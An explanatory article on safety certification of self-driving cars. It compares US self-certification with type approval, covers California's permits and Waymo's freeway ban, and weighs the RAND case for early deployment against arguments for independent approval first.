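# Safety certification of self-driving cars and whether the debate is settled

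## What has to be approved, and who approves it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software steers, brakes and accelerates, using cameras, radar, laser sensors and maps, while no human watches the road. Engineers have tested such cars on public roads since about 2009, and in a number of American cities paying passengers now ride in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Governments have long regulated cars and drivers through separate institutions, and much of the dispute over certification arises because a self-driving car is both. People disagree about how safe such a car must be before it carries the public, who should decide, and whether an authority should approve the car in advance or step in after something goes wrong.

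### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most regulators take their terms from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, which writes technical standards for the vehicle industry. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts vehicle features into six levels, according to how much of the driving a feature does on a sustained basis and what is left for the human.

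| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human, with help in steering or in speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human, who must supervise throughout | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, until it asks the human to take over | Automated driving in traffic jams |
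| 4 | High driving automation | System, within set limits | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, everywhere | None on sale |

The important boundary for regulators is between Level 2 and Level 3. Features up to Level 2 assist a human driver, who must watch the road the whole time. A feature at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within stated limits. In a one-page chart of the levels, SAE (2021) tells the user of a Level 2 feature "You are driving", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 upward, the wording is "You are not driving", even for someone in the driver's seat.

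Responsibility tends to depend on whether a human or the ADS was driving. When a car with a Level 2 feature runs a red light, a human was driving, so police, courts and insurers can handle the case much as they would any other. When an ADS runs the same light, nobody in the car was driving, so someone else has to answer for it, such as the manufacturer or the company that operates the fleet. Lawmakers have built on SAE's levels, but these are an engineering classification and do not determine legal liability by themselves. Level 3 is awkward because the human may look away but must take over when the system reaches its limits.

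SAE assigns roles by how the system is designed, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. A company can therefore sell a very capable system, require the customer to supervise it, and leave the customer responsible. An SAE level describes the feature in use at a given moment, and one car may have features at several levels.

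Humans may still be involved when the driver's seat is empty. Fleet operators employ remote assistance staff, who advise or direct a car over a network when its software cannot reliably choose what to do. Speaking to Sataua (2026) for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the word "autonomous" for this reason and said he prefers "highly automated".

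### The operational design domain

California's regulations define an ADS's operational design domain as the conditions in which the system is designed to operate properly, including the area, type of road, range of speeds, weather and time of day.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is one example. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain that California approved for its public service on 21 November 2025. Inside a mapped area, the cars may use freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at any legal speed and any hour. The domain includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, the ADS is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. Waymo can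 also set tighter limits than the permit does, for instance by keeping cars away from certain road features or pulling them back in bad weather.

Other companies have had much narrower domains. A 2025 version of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as limited to 40 miles per hour in Foster City and 45 in a small part of San Francisco, in conditions no worse than light rain and fog. WeRide, a Chinese developer, could test only by day in San Jose and Santa Clara. Every approval for one of these cars covers only particular places and conditions, and a crash rate from one domain is weak evidence of how the same software would perform in another.

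Approval of a domain does not prove that the car can handle everything inside it. Freeways were part of Waymo's approved domain when its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Because of these incidents, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to the company's permit on 11 November 2026, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

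### How a car reaches the road under self-certification

The United States uses self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, writes binding rules called the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). They cover equipment and design, such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. A manufacturer runs whatever tests it considers necessary and declares that its car meets every standard that applies. It can then sell the car without a federal official inspecting or approving the model first.

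Federal oversight mostly comes afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a survey written for the US Congress, sets out the sequence:

1. NHTSA learns of a possible problem from a manufacturer, owner, dealer or police force, or from reports online.
2. It can demand information from the manufacturer or obtain equipment and check it against the standards.
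3. It may open a formal investigation, which generally takes between 4 and 18 months.
4. If it finds that vehicles break a standard, or have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, it can require a recall. The manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the repair, or provide a replacement.

Many manufacturers also start recalls before NHTSA orders them. A recalled self-driving car may not need to visit a garage, because the company can send new software over the air. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over a software error in February 2024.

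A car can meet every written standard and still have a safety defect, so NHTSA can use its power over defects to act against dangerous driving by an ADS, even though no federal standard describes how an ADS should drive. But it needs evidence of a defect, and most such evidence comes from cars already in use.

Federal law is stricter about cars without the usual controls. Many FMVSS assume a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals, so a manufacturer that leaves these out may be unable to certify the car. It must then ask NHTSA for an exemption under Part 555, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted one exemption granted for an automated vehicle, to the delivery company Nuro in 2020, and one application under review, from Zoox. Most driverless fleets have avoided the problem by keeping the wheel and pedals. Oddly, whether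 a robotaxi needs federal permission depends on whether it has a steering wheel, even one that nobody uses, and not on how well it drives. NHTSA has begun to rewrite some of these standards, with a final rule on protecting occupants in 2022 and further proposals in 2026.

### How a car reaches the road under type approval

The European Union, Japan and much of the rest of the world use type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before it can be sold. The manufacturer submits technical documents and sample vehicles. A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, runs or witnesses tests against the applicable regulations. If the samples pass, the authority issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then mass-produce the model, declaring that each car matches the approved type, and the authority checks that production continues to match the samples.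 If the manufacturer later makes a change that affects the approval, including a software change, it may have to return to the authority.

Many of the technical regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. Countries that apply the same regulation generally accept one another's approvals under it, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the tests in each market.

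Authorities can still act against a type-approved model that turns out to be dangerous, including through a recall. In practice, type approval differs from the American system when a technology is new. An American manufacturer can usually sell a feature that no standard forbids. Under type approval, a feature that no regulation covers may have no ordinary route to market, and the manufacturer has to wait for a new rule or seek special permission. Supporters of type approval regard the delay as a safeguard. Critics object that people go on dying in ordinary crashes while officials write the rule.

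### Why neither system tested driving

Neither system originally covered how a car behaves in traffic, because other authorities regulated drivers. Vehicle regulators required brakes to stop the car within a certain distance, but a person decided when to press the pedal. A licensing authority had already tested that person, and police and courts could fine reckless drivers or take away their licences.

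International law rested on the same assumption. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, required every moving vehicle to have a driver in control. Its member states loosened this requirement in 2016. A further amendment, in force since July 2022, lets an automated driving system satisfy it under certain conditions.

An ADS makes the decisions that driver licensing used to regulate, but the human driving test does not transfer well to software. An examiner who watches a teenager drive for half an hour also relies on things the test does not check, such as ordinary eyesight, common sense about what a child near a ball may do next, and a wish to stay alive. Software may pass the same test and then fail at something no human would find difficult. It also changes with every update, and one fault can affect thousands of cars on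 the same day. Regulators have therefore had to decide what should replace the driving test. United Nations rules of 2026 bring driving behaviour within type approval. American federal law had no equivalent standard as of March 2026.

### Who does what in the United States

There is a gap between federal and state regulation of self-driving cars. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, checks compliance and investigates defects. The states license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set the rules on insurance and liability. The National Transportation Safety Board, another federal body, investigates selected crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall or write a standard.

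Where a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with an identical standard. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so states have been able to set their own conditions. By February 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that 43 states had passed some legislation on automated vehicles. The laws differ on whether a company needs a permit, whether a backup driver must sit in the car, and whether the company may charge for rides, so the same car may require a detailed application in one state and very little in another. Developers complain that this variation makes expansion harder.

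California has the most elaborate arrangement, with two agencies acting in sequence. The DMV decides whether an automated car may use the roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means use by the public. Waymo gained authority to test with a safety driver in 2014 and without one in October 2018, and received a deployment permit in 2021. According to the DMV, a manufacturer seeking a deployment permit must identify its operational design domain and certify that it meets a list of safety, insurance and registration requirements. California therefore requires permission in advance but still relies partly on the company's own declaration.

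The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, then decides whether the company may carry passengers, and on what terms. Its concerns include passengers' safety when there is no driver to ask for help. After the DMV expanded Waymo's domain in November 2025 to include more of the state, such as San Diego and Sacramento, Waymo had to ask the Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The two steps can be quick. The DMV approved an earlier amendment on 17 March 2025, and the Commission approved it on 1 May.

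### Three terms that recur in the debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, analysis or data from the road. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power used safety cases long before developers of self-driving cars did.

A safety management system is the set of documented, audited processes a company uses to find, assess and reduce risks over a product's life. It concerns the organisation more than the car. For example, it sets out who can stop a launch and how the company handles an engineer's report of a safety concern.

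In 2021, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA has amended it several times, most recently in April 2025, when it extended some deadlines and changed which crashes companies must report. The resulting data include crashes but not miles driven, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

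Before the order, NHTSA relied largely on companies' goodwill. Since 2017 it has invited them to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. By March 2026, 33 companies had accepted, but the public could read only 24 of the assessments.

### Timeline and present scale

- **June 2011:** Nevada passes the first law in the world to authorise automated cars.
- **March 2018:** An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
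- **April 2018:** California's rules for public deployment take effect.
- **June 2020:** The United Nations vehicle forum adopts its first regulation for a Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane.
- **June 2021:** NHTSA issues the Standing General Order.
- **March 2022:** NHTSA adapts its occupant-protection standards to cars without manual controls.
- **October 2023:** California suspends the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars drags a pedestrian.
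- **May 2024:** Britain's Automated Vehicles Act becomes law.
- **November 2025:** Waymo begins to offer passengers freeway trips in California.
- **March 2026:** NHTSA proposes changes to standards on gear selection, windscreens and wipers for cars without manual controls.
- **November 2026:** California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company pauses driverless freeway rides nationwide.

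The November ban left the rest of Waymo's service running. The company provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to Sataua, and its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Reports differ on how many places Waymo serves. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, while Potter gave 15 metropolitan areas a few hours later.

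Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Based on the company's national figure, that is probably around two thirds of all its rides. Most of the country's largest driverless service therefore depends on permits from two state agencies.

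## The case for early deployment

The argument for deploying driverless cars early starts with deaths in ordinary crashes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts US traffic deaths in 2025 at an estimated 36,640, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 deaths, more than 90 a day, and a rate of 1.02.

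Both rates are close to record lows, and deaths have fallen every year since 2021, when 43,230 people died. But the rate was already 1.08 in 2014, so there has been little progress over the longer period. James Owens, a former acting head of NHTSA who is now chief legal and policy officer at Nuro, argues in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that cars have become steadily safer, but human drivers have cancelled out the gain through speeding, drinking and distraction. More policing might help, but Owens doubts that enough of it would be politically acceptable.

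Advocates of early deployment argue that regulators should allow self-driving cars on the road once they are modestly safer than human drivers. If regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect, advocates say, some people will die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. Mark Rosekind made this argument in 2016 while running NHTSA. He warned that the wait for perfection would be very long and asked how many lives might be lost in the meantime, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

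### The RAND model

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the non-profit RAND Corporation compared releasing self-driving cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

In simplified form, their model calculates each year's deaths like this:

deaths = total miles × [(human share of miles × human death rate) + (automated share of miles × automated death rate)]

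*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model in which the user sets how conditions change over time. The inputs include growth in travel, improvement in ordinary cars, how quickly people adopt automated cars, and how safe automated cars are at first and later. The user also decides whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements. The model calculates what would follow if these assumptions were right, but does not predict the inputs themselves.

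Kalra and Groves modelled early and later release of self-driving cars in 500 different futures. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them over 15 years, and in every combination they tried over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In the futures most favourable to waiting, the long-run death tolls were about equal. In some of the others, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

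In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. From 2040 onward, the cars are about equally safe in both scenarios, so the remaining difference comes from how much of the driving they do.

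### An invented example

This example illustrates the trade-off with invented figures, not RAND's. Suppose human drivers in a country would kill 10,000 people a year for the next 30 years. The country can release self-driving cars now, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, or wait ten years until they are 90% safer. The number of lives saved each year is 10,000 times the cars' share of miles driven times their safety advantage.

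| Years | Release now | Lives saved | Wait ten years | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10% of miles, 10% safer | 1,000 | None on the road | 0 |
| 11–20 | 40% of miles, 50% safer | 20,000 | 10% of miles, 90% safer | 9,000 |
| 21–30 | 70% of miles, 90% safer | 63,000 | 40% of miles, 90% safer | 36,000 |
| Total | | 84,000 | | 45,000 |

Releasing the cars early saves 39,000 more lives than waiting, but few of those lives are saved in the first decade, when the cars are only slightly better drivers than people. Almost all of the gain comes later and depends on what the early start makes possible.

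The result can also reverse if buyers trust the nearly perfect cars enough to adopt them at once. If those cars covered 40% of miles in the second decade and 70% in the third, waiting would save 99,000 lives, compared with 84,000 for early release.

### What the result depends on

The case for early deployment therefore depends partly on adoption. Waiting leads to many additional deaths if a late start delays the replacement of human drivers, but far fewer if buyers largely catch up. Kalra and Groves allowed for some catching up, as in the pair of futures above, and still found that early release saved more lives.

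The case for early deployment also depends on whether the cars need wide deployment to improve. In 2017 Kalra and Groves of RAND argued that they do, because the software learns largely from driving experience, which small test fleets accumulate slowly. Waiting could save as many lives as early release if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but Kalra and Groves considered this implausible.

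Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles without a driver, which is few beside the roughly 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive every year. In *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), testimony to the US Senate, Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association put Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco 89% below that of human drivers. If that comparison is roughly right, Waymo gained a large safety advantage with a tiny share of the traffic, though it needed public roads to do so and chose where its cars would drive. Its example supports gradual release through a fleet that the developer controls, which differs from both of the consumer policies that Kalra and Groves compared.

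The model also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to measure this before the cars were in wide use.

The case for early deployment counts every life equally. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls the harm done by delay perhaps the strongest argument against research into how these cars should behave ethically, since such research might delay their deployment. Its reply draws on the philosopher Patrick Lin, who has argued that reducing total deaths could still be wrong if it came at one group's expense. If fewer people died inside cars but more cyclists died, the public might reasonably reject that trade-off.

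### Why this side prefers self-certification

Supporters of early deployment generally want to keep self-certification. Owens objects to type approval mainly because it causes delay. Even testing may have to wait for a new rule or a pilot scheme, a process Owens calls "neither quick nor nimble". In the United States, by contrast, carmakers introduced electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking long before any rule required them. By the time NHTSA finished its standard for stability control, most new cars already met it.

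Owens expects the first full set of federal standards for automated driving to take about a decade. If companies had to wait for those standards, they could not deploy until the mid-2030s. But the United Nations forum produced its rules in 2026, so slowness is now a weaker argument against type approval. Owens anticipated this and warned that investment might move abroad once other countries had set requirements for self-driving cars.

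Another complaint is that detailed rules fix a design too early. People who write a standard have existing vehicles in mind, and software changes much faster than the standard does. Owens gives the example of a delivery vehicle with no room for people. Federal rules no longer require it to have a windscreen, but in 2025 it was unclear whether they still required windscreen wipers. This is a good example of an obsolete rule, though it comes from the American system. The example counts against prescriptive standards in general, but an authority could approve cars in advance without prescribing their design.

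The more serious argument is that tests cannot cover most real driving. American law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so NHTSA concentrates on common situations that a laboratory can reproduce. Its standard for car brakes has more than 20 test procedures, and Owens points out that no reasonable person thinks they cover most real braking. Testing an ADS is harder still, because unusual events are numerous even though each one is rare. A developer might also tune its software to pass a known test, much as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Owens thinks NHTSA could prevent that by varying the test conditions, but would still leave the rare events to investigations and recalls, as the agency does with ordinary cars.

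The case for early deployment has considerable merit, because a car could pass every test officials thought of and then encounter something nobody had anticipated. However, if regulators rely on recalls to deal with such events, the car will first encounter them on a public road, with other people nearby.

The industry does support some regulation. Farrah wants Congress to have NHTSA require a safety case from every company that deploys an ADS commercially. The company would explain how its system detects other road users, obeys traffic law and reaches a minimal risk condition, and would provide the document on request. Farrah also supports a national database of incidents. Owens wants NHTSA to develop basic driving tests, which the brief compares to a driving licence, and describes California's permit programme as "reasonably well-designed". Under both federal proposals, though, the manufacturer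 would still decide whether its car was ready. Several bills before Congress in 2026 include parts of these proposals.

These advocates have an interest in the outcome. Farrah's association represents Waymo, Zoox, Uber and many other companies in the industry, and Owens works for one of them but wrote the policy brief in a personal capacity. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro at the time of the research, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced it. These ties are a reason to check the model's assumptions carefully, which anyone can do by changing its inputs.

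### The 94% figure

For years, promoters of self-driving cars claimed that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from a 2005–2007 NHTSA survey. Its investigators identified a "critical reason" for each crash and assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases. Popular Science traced how Elaine Chao, then transportation secretary, turned this into a claim that human error was the major factor in 94% of all fatal crashes.

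NHTSA's own survey did not support that reading. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) pointed out that the agency had described the critical reason as often the last failure in a chain of events, and had warned readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver turns across an unlit crossing on a fast road and hits a pedestrian, the critical reason might be that the driver failed to look, but a street lamp or a lower speed limit might also have saved the pedestrian's life.

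NHTSA nevertheless put the claim on its web page on the benefits of automated vehicles. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reported that Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, pressed the agency to stop using it and called its continued use "dangerous". In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Homendy explained that the board's investigators look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the driver. Blaming drivers for nearly every crash gives officials an excuse to neglect the other factors.

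Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them with software would not cut crashes by 94%, because software makes its own mistakes. It may brake for no reason or fail to recognise something that any person would.

The case for early deployment doesn't depend on the claim that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. RAND's article for the public repeats the claim, but the model doesn't use it. The model assumes only that the car is safer than the average driver, for whatever reason. The rebuttal of the claim weakens the optimistic later years of the scenarios more, because cars can become 90% safer than people only if better driving could prevent nearly all serious crashes.

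Narrower figures support the case more accurately. Speeding played a part in 29% of road deaths in 2024, according to Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*, and a car that keeps to the limit removes that risk from its own driving. Owens cites an NHTSA finding that at least 45% of deaths in 2020 involved speeding, alcohol or an unfastened seat belt. Self-driving cars may not prevent all of these deaths, because a passenger in a driverless taxi can also leave a seat belt unfastened.

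Koopman (2023) argued in testimony to a House committee that people could drive more safely even without automation. Recent statistics support this view, as the American death rate per mile fell by about a fifth between 2021 and 2025, and driverless cars did far too little of the driving to explain the drop. A falling human death rate reduces the number of lives that early deployment can save, but it does not make waiting better than deploying, since a country can improve its roads and admit safer cars at the same time.

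### The risk of a backlash

Early deployment could also defeat its own purpose. If a bad crash turned the public against self-driving cars, governments might stop all of them, and people who would later have been saved, according to the model, would die. Kalra herself told RAND that a major backlash might lead to "the greatest loss of life over time", and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Owens likewise warns that one company's mistakes can damage the whole industry.

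Suppose that, in the invented example, the country releases the cars now, bans them after ten years, and readmits them ten years later, when they again cover 10% of miles and are 50% safer. Early release would then save 6,000 lives over the 30 years instead of 84,000. If waiting carried no risk of a ban and was certain to save 45,000 lives, early release would save more lives on average only if its chance of leading to the ban was below one half.

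A ban is plausible at that level of safety. In the first decade of the example, the cars would kill 900 people a year where human drivers would have killed 1,000 over the same miles, but news reports would be about the 900. Farrah answers that familiarity builds trust, and the testimony cites a J.D. Power survey in which 77% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car were comfortable with tests on public roads, compared with 35% of non-riders in the same cities. Some of that gap must exist because people who are nervous about self-driving cars avoid riding in them.

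So far, American regulators have mostly acted against the company involved rather than the whole industry. California let Waymo keep operating when it suspended Cruise, and the state's later action against Waymo covered only freeways. But those fleets had hundreds or low thousands of cars, while the policy that Kalra and Groves examined would let anyone buy a car only 10% safer than a human driver.

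## The case for independent approval first

Most people who want independent approval also hope that self-driving cars will save lives. According to the Congressional Research Service, American safety groups see potential benefits in the technology but generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy it. Their main objection is that, under self-certification, the company that has spent heavily on a car also judges whether it is ready for the public.

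Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the main author of UL 4600, an industry standard for building a safety case. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he set three conditions for removing the safety driver. The car should conform to the industry's own safety standards, should not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and should not drive in a way that would be negligent in a human. He also called for independent assessment, but would let companies certify for themselves that they met the standards, which is less strict than type approval.

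Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants self-driving cars to be certified more like aircraft. In *Missy Cummings*, a 2025 podcast from the Center for Auto Safety, she proposed a two-stage test. Examiners would first show the car's software still images and check how reliably it classified them. If it passed, they would test how well it recognised objects while moving.

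Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked a House subcommittee in January 2026 for mandatory standards, data collection and independent review. He called reliance on voluntary standards "a fool's errand" (Brooks, 2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and of consumer, health and safety groups, also wants minimum federal standards, including a "vision test" of whether a car detects and responds to what is around it. The European Union already requires approval, and in 2016 the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit body in Brussels, asked it to add the equivalent of a driving test that covers dangers to people outside the car as well as to its occupants.

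### Consent

Brooks told Congress that people killed by these cars would be victims of "an experiment for which they did not volunteer". Unlike a passenger, a cyclist in the next lane has not chosen to take part and gains nothing from the trip. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a similar shift of risk over time. If a company deploys an immature car so that its software can improve, people on the road today bear extra risk for the benefit of people on the road later.

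A drug company could not justify a trial of a new cancer drug just by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway during the trial. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier finds both this comparison and the argument that self-driving cars would save lives compelling.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that nobody consented to human drivers either. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized". Some teenagers who pass a driving test will kill someone, and pedestrians have no say over which teenagers pass.

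Taken strictly, the consent argument would forbid even government-approved cars, because a certificate doesn't obtain the cyclist's consent any more than a company's declaration does. It works better as an argument about who may accept a risk on other people's behalf. In emergency medicine, American researchers may sometimes test a treatment on patients who can't consent, but an independent board must approve the study first and the researchers must consult the local community. By that standard, a public authority has a better claim than the manufacturer to decide for the cyclist.

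### The same driver in every car

A software fault is present in every car that runs the same version, whereas a careless driver endangers the people near one car. Koopman and Widen list several events that could make hundreds of cars fail at once, including a bad update, a power cut that disables traffic lights, and an overloaded mobile network. They warn that such failures could invalidate safety forecasts that treat crashes as independent.

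Suppose that 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any day. On average, one of them makes a serious mistake each day, and the chance that ten or more do on the same day is roughly one in nine million. Now suppose that 1,000 cars share a software fault that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of affecting all of them. The average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 cars fail together, about once every three years. The fleet would have a 48% chance of going two years without a failure, and its record would then look perfect despite the fault.

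Cummings argues that automation moves human error from driving to programming, where it can stay hidden for a long time. Her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, describes a Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected a correct reading from the laser sensor. Other Cruise cars with that software could have made the same mistake.

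Shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car after a crash, whereas what one human driver learns from a crash does little for other drivers. The company can also try an update on a few cars before sending it to the rest. Prior approval would catch a shared fault only if the examiners thought to look for it.

Outsiders sometimes think of problems that a company has missed. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights, and Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with their cars' requests for help. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, points out that a federal advisory committee had warned of this combination a year earlier. Waymo had planned for individual broken lights but not for a wider failure. An independent reviewer who had read the committee's report could have asked Waymo about that risk before the cars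 blocked the streets.

### What an average can hide

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the United States and that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, everyone who dies is a child on a marked crossing near a school, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen. Like the philosopher Patrick Lin, he thinks a lower total is not enough if one group bears the harm, and he adds that people care whether the car was driving recklessly.

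Koopman and Widen add that courts do not excuse negligence because of a good record, so someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold the manufacturer to the same standard of care as a human driver.

Real averages can also leave things out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* notes that the study counted only collisions, not cases in which cars passed stopped school buses, parked in bike lanes or blocked emergency vehicles. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, similarly distinguishes how a robotaxi performs on an average road from how it will perform when conditions become unruly.

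Opponents can answer that a large fall in deaths matters more than how evenly the danger is spread, and that human drivers already put pedestrians at great risk. Koopman responds by treating average safety as one of several minimum requirements. A car would fail if it were safer overall but more dangerous to pedestrians. It would not have to be perfect to pass, as long as it met every requirement.

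This is a persuasive aim, but it makes approval in advance harder. If wheelchair users were involved in one in 500 serious crashes, a fleet would have to drive about 500 times as far to measure the risk to them as precisely as the risk to everyone. No test fleet could do that before launch. An authority could still check whether a company had tested its software with wheelchair users, and require it to report later crashes in enough detail to reveal a pattern.

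### Who holds the evidence

A self-driving car records much of what happens in a crash, but the company usually controls the recording. After a 2023 crash, according to Smith, Cruise showed regulators a video of another driver hitting a pedestrian but did not mention that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. In Smith's other example, which involves driver assistance, a Tesla ran a stop sign in 2019, killing one person and seriously injuring another. For years Tesla insisted that it did not have key data about the crash. After an independent expert recovered the data from the car, the company acknowledged that it had a copy on its servers.

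Brooks therefore criticizes proposals that would let a company withhold its safety case unless officials demanded it. He compared such a document to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". One of the 34 questions for regulators in the Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) is whether qualified independent auditors have passed the safety case. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman objects to companies assigning blame for crashes using data they do not publish.

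Companies reply that the technology is proprietary and that only its makers understand it well enough to judge it. In *Manufacturer self-certification of AVs?*, Mihelic (2026) answers with a precedent from trucking, where manufacturers of electronic logging devices used to certify their own products. The federal government has since removed some of these devices from its list and now requires authorised third parties to certify new ones.

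Still, the problem of withheld evidence does not by itself require approval in advance. The Insurance Institute could check Waymo's safety record because companies had to report crashes to state and federal agencies. A wider duty to report, with severe penalties for concealment, would deal with much of the problem after launch. An independent audit is most useful before launch, when there are few crashes to report and the public depends more on the company's own tests.

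### Recalls after harm

Brooks describes NHTSA's power over defects as limited and often "incredibly slow". Koopman adds that a recall requires a specific defect, such as a car's tendency to drive into floodwater. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars might miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions. The roads could become more dangerous, because most of today's drivers are older and safer, yet there might be no single defect that would justify a recall.

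Recalls do not always come after an injury, however. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose driver-assistance software let them roll through stop signs, although it knew of no crashes that this had caused. Koopman also worries that frequent software updates will produce more recalls than NHTSA can manage. But frequent updates would strain an approval system too, because an authority that had examined one version would have to decide which later changes to examine.

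### The comparison with aviation

In *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) told the Senate that the Federal Aviation Administration would never let an airliner land automatically without test evidence that the agency had approved. She argued that nobody should certify a self-driving car until its manufacturer had disclosed how it tested the car and released the data for experts to check.

The comparison is reasonable in several ways. In both industries, a software fault can kill people and affect a whole fleet, and passengers cannot judge the design for themselves. In a 2014 article attached to the testimony, Cummings and Jason Ryan report that the accident rate for commercial jets had fallen from about 4 per million departures in the mid-1970s to 1.4, and they describe automation as a key reason.

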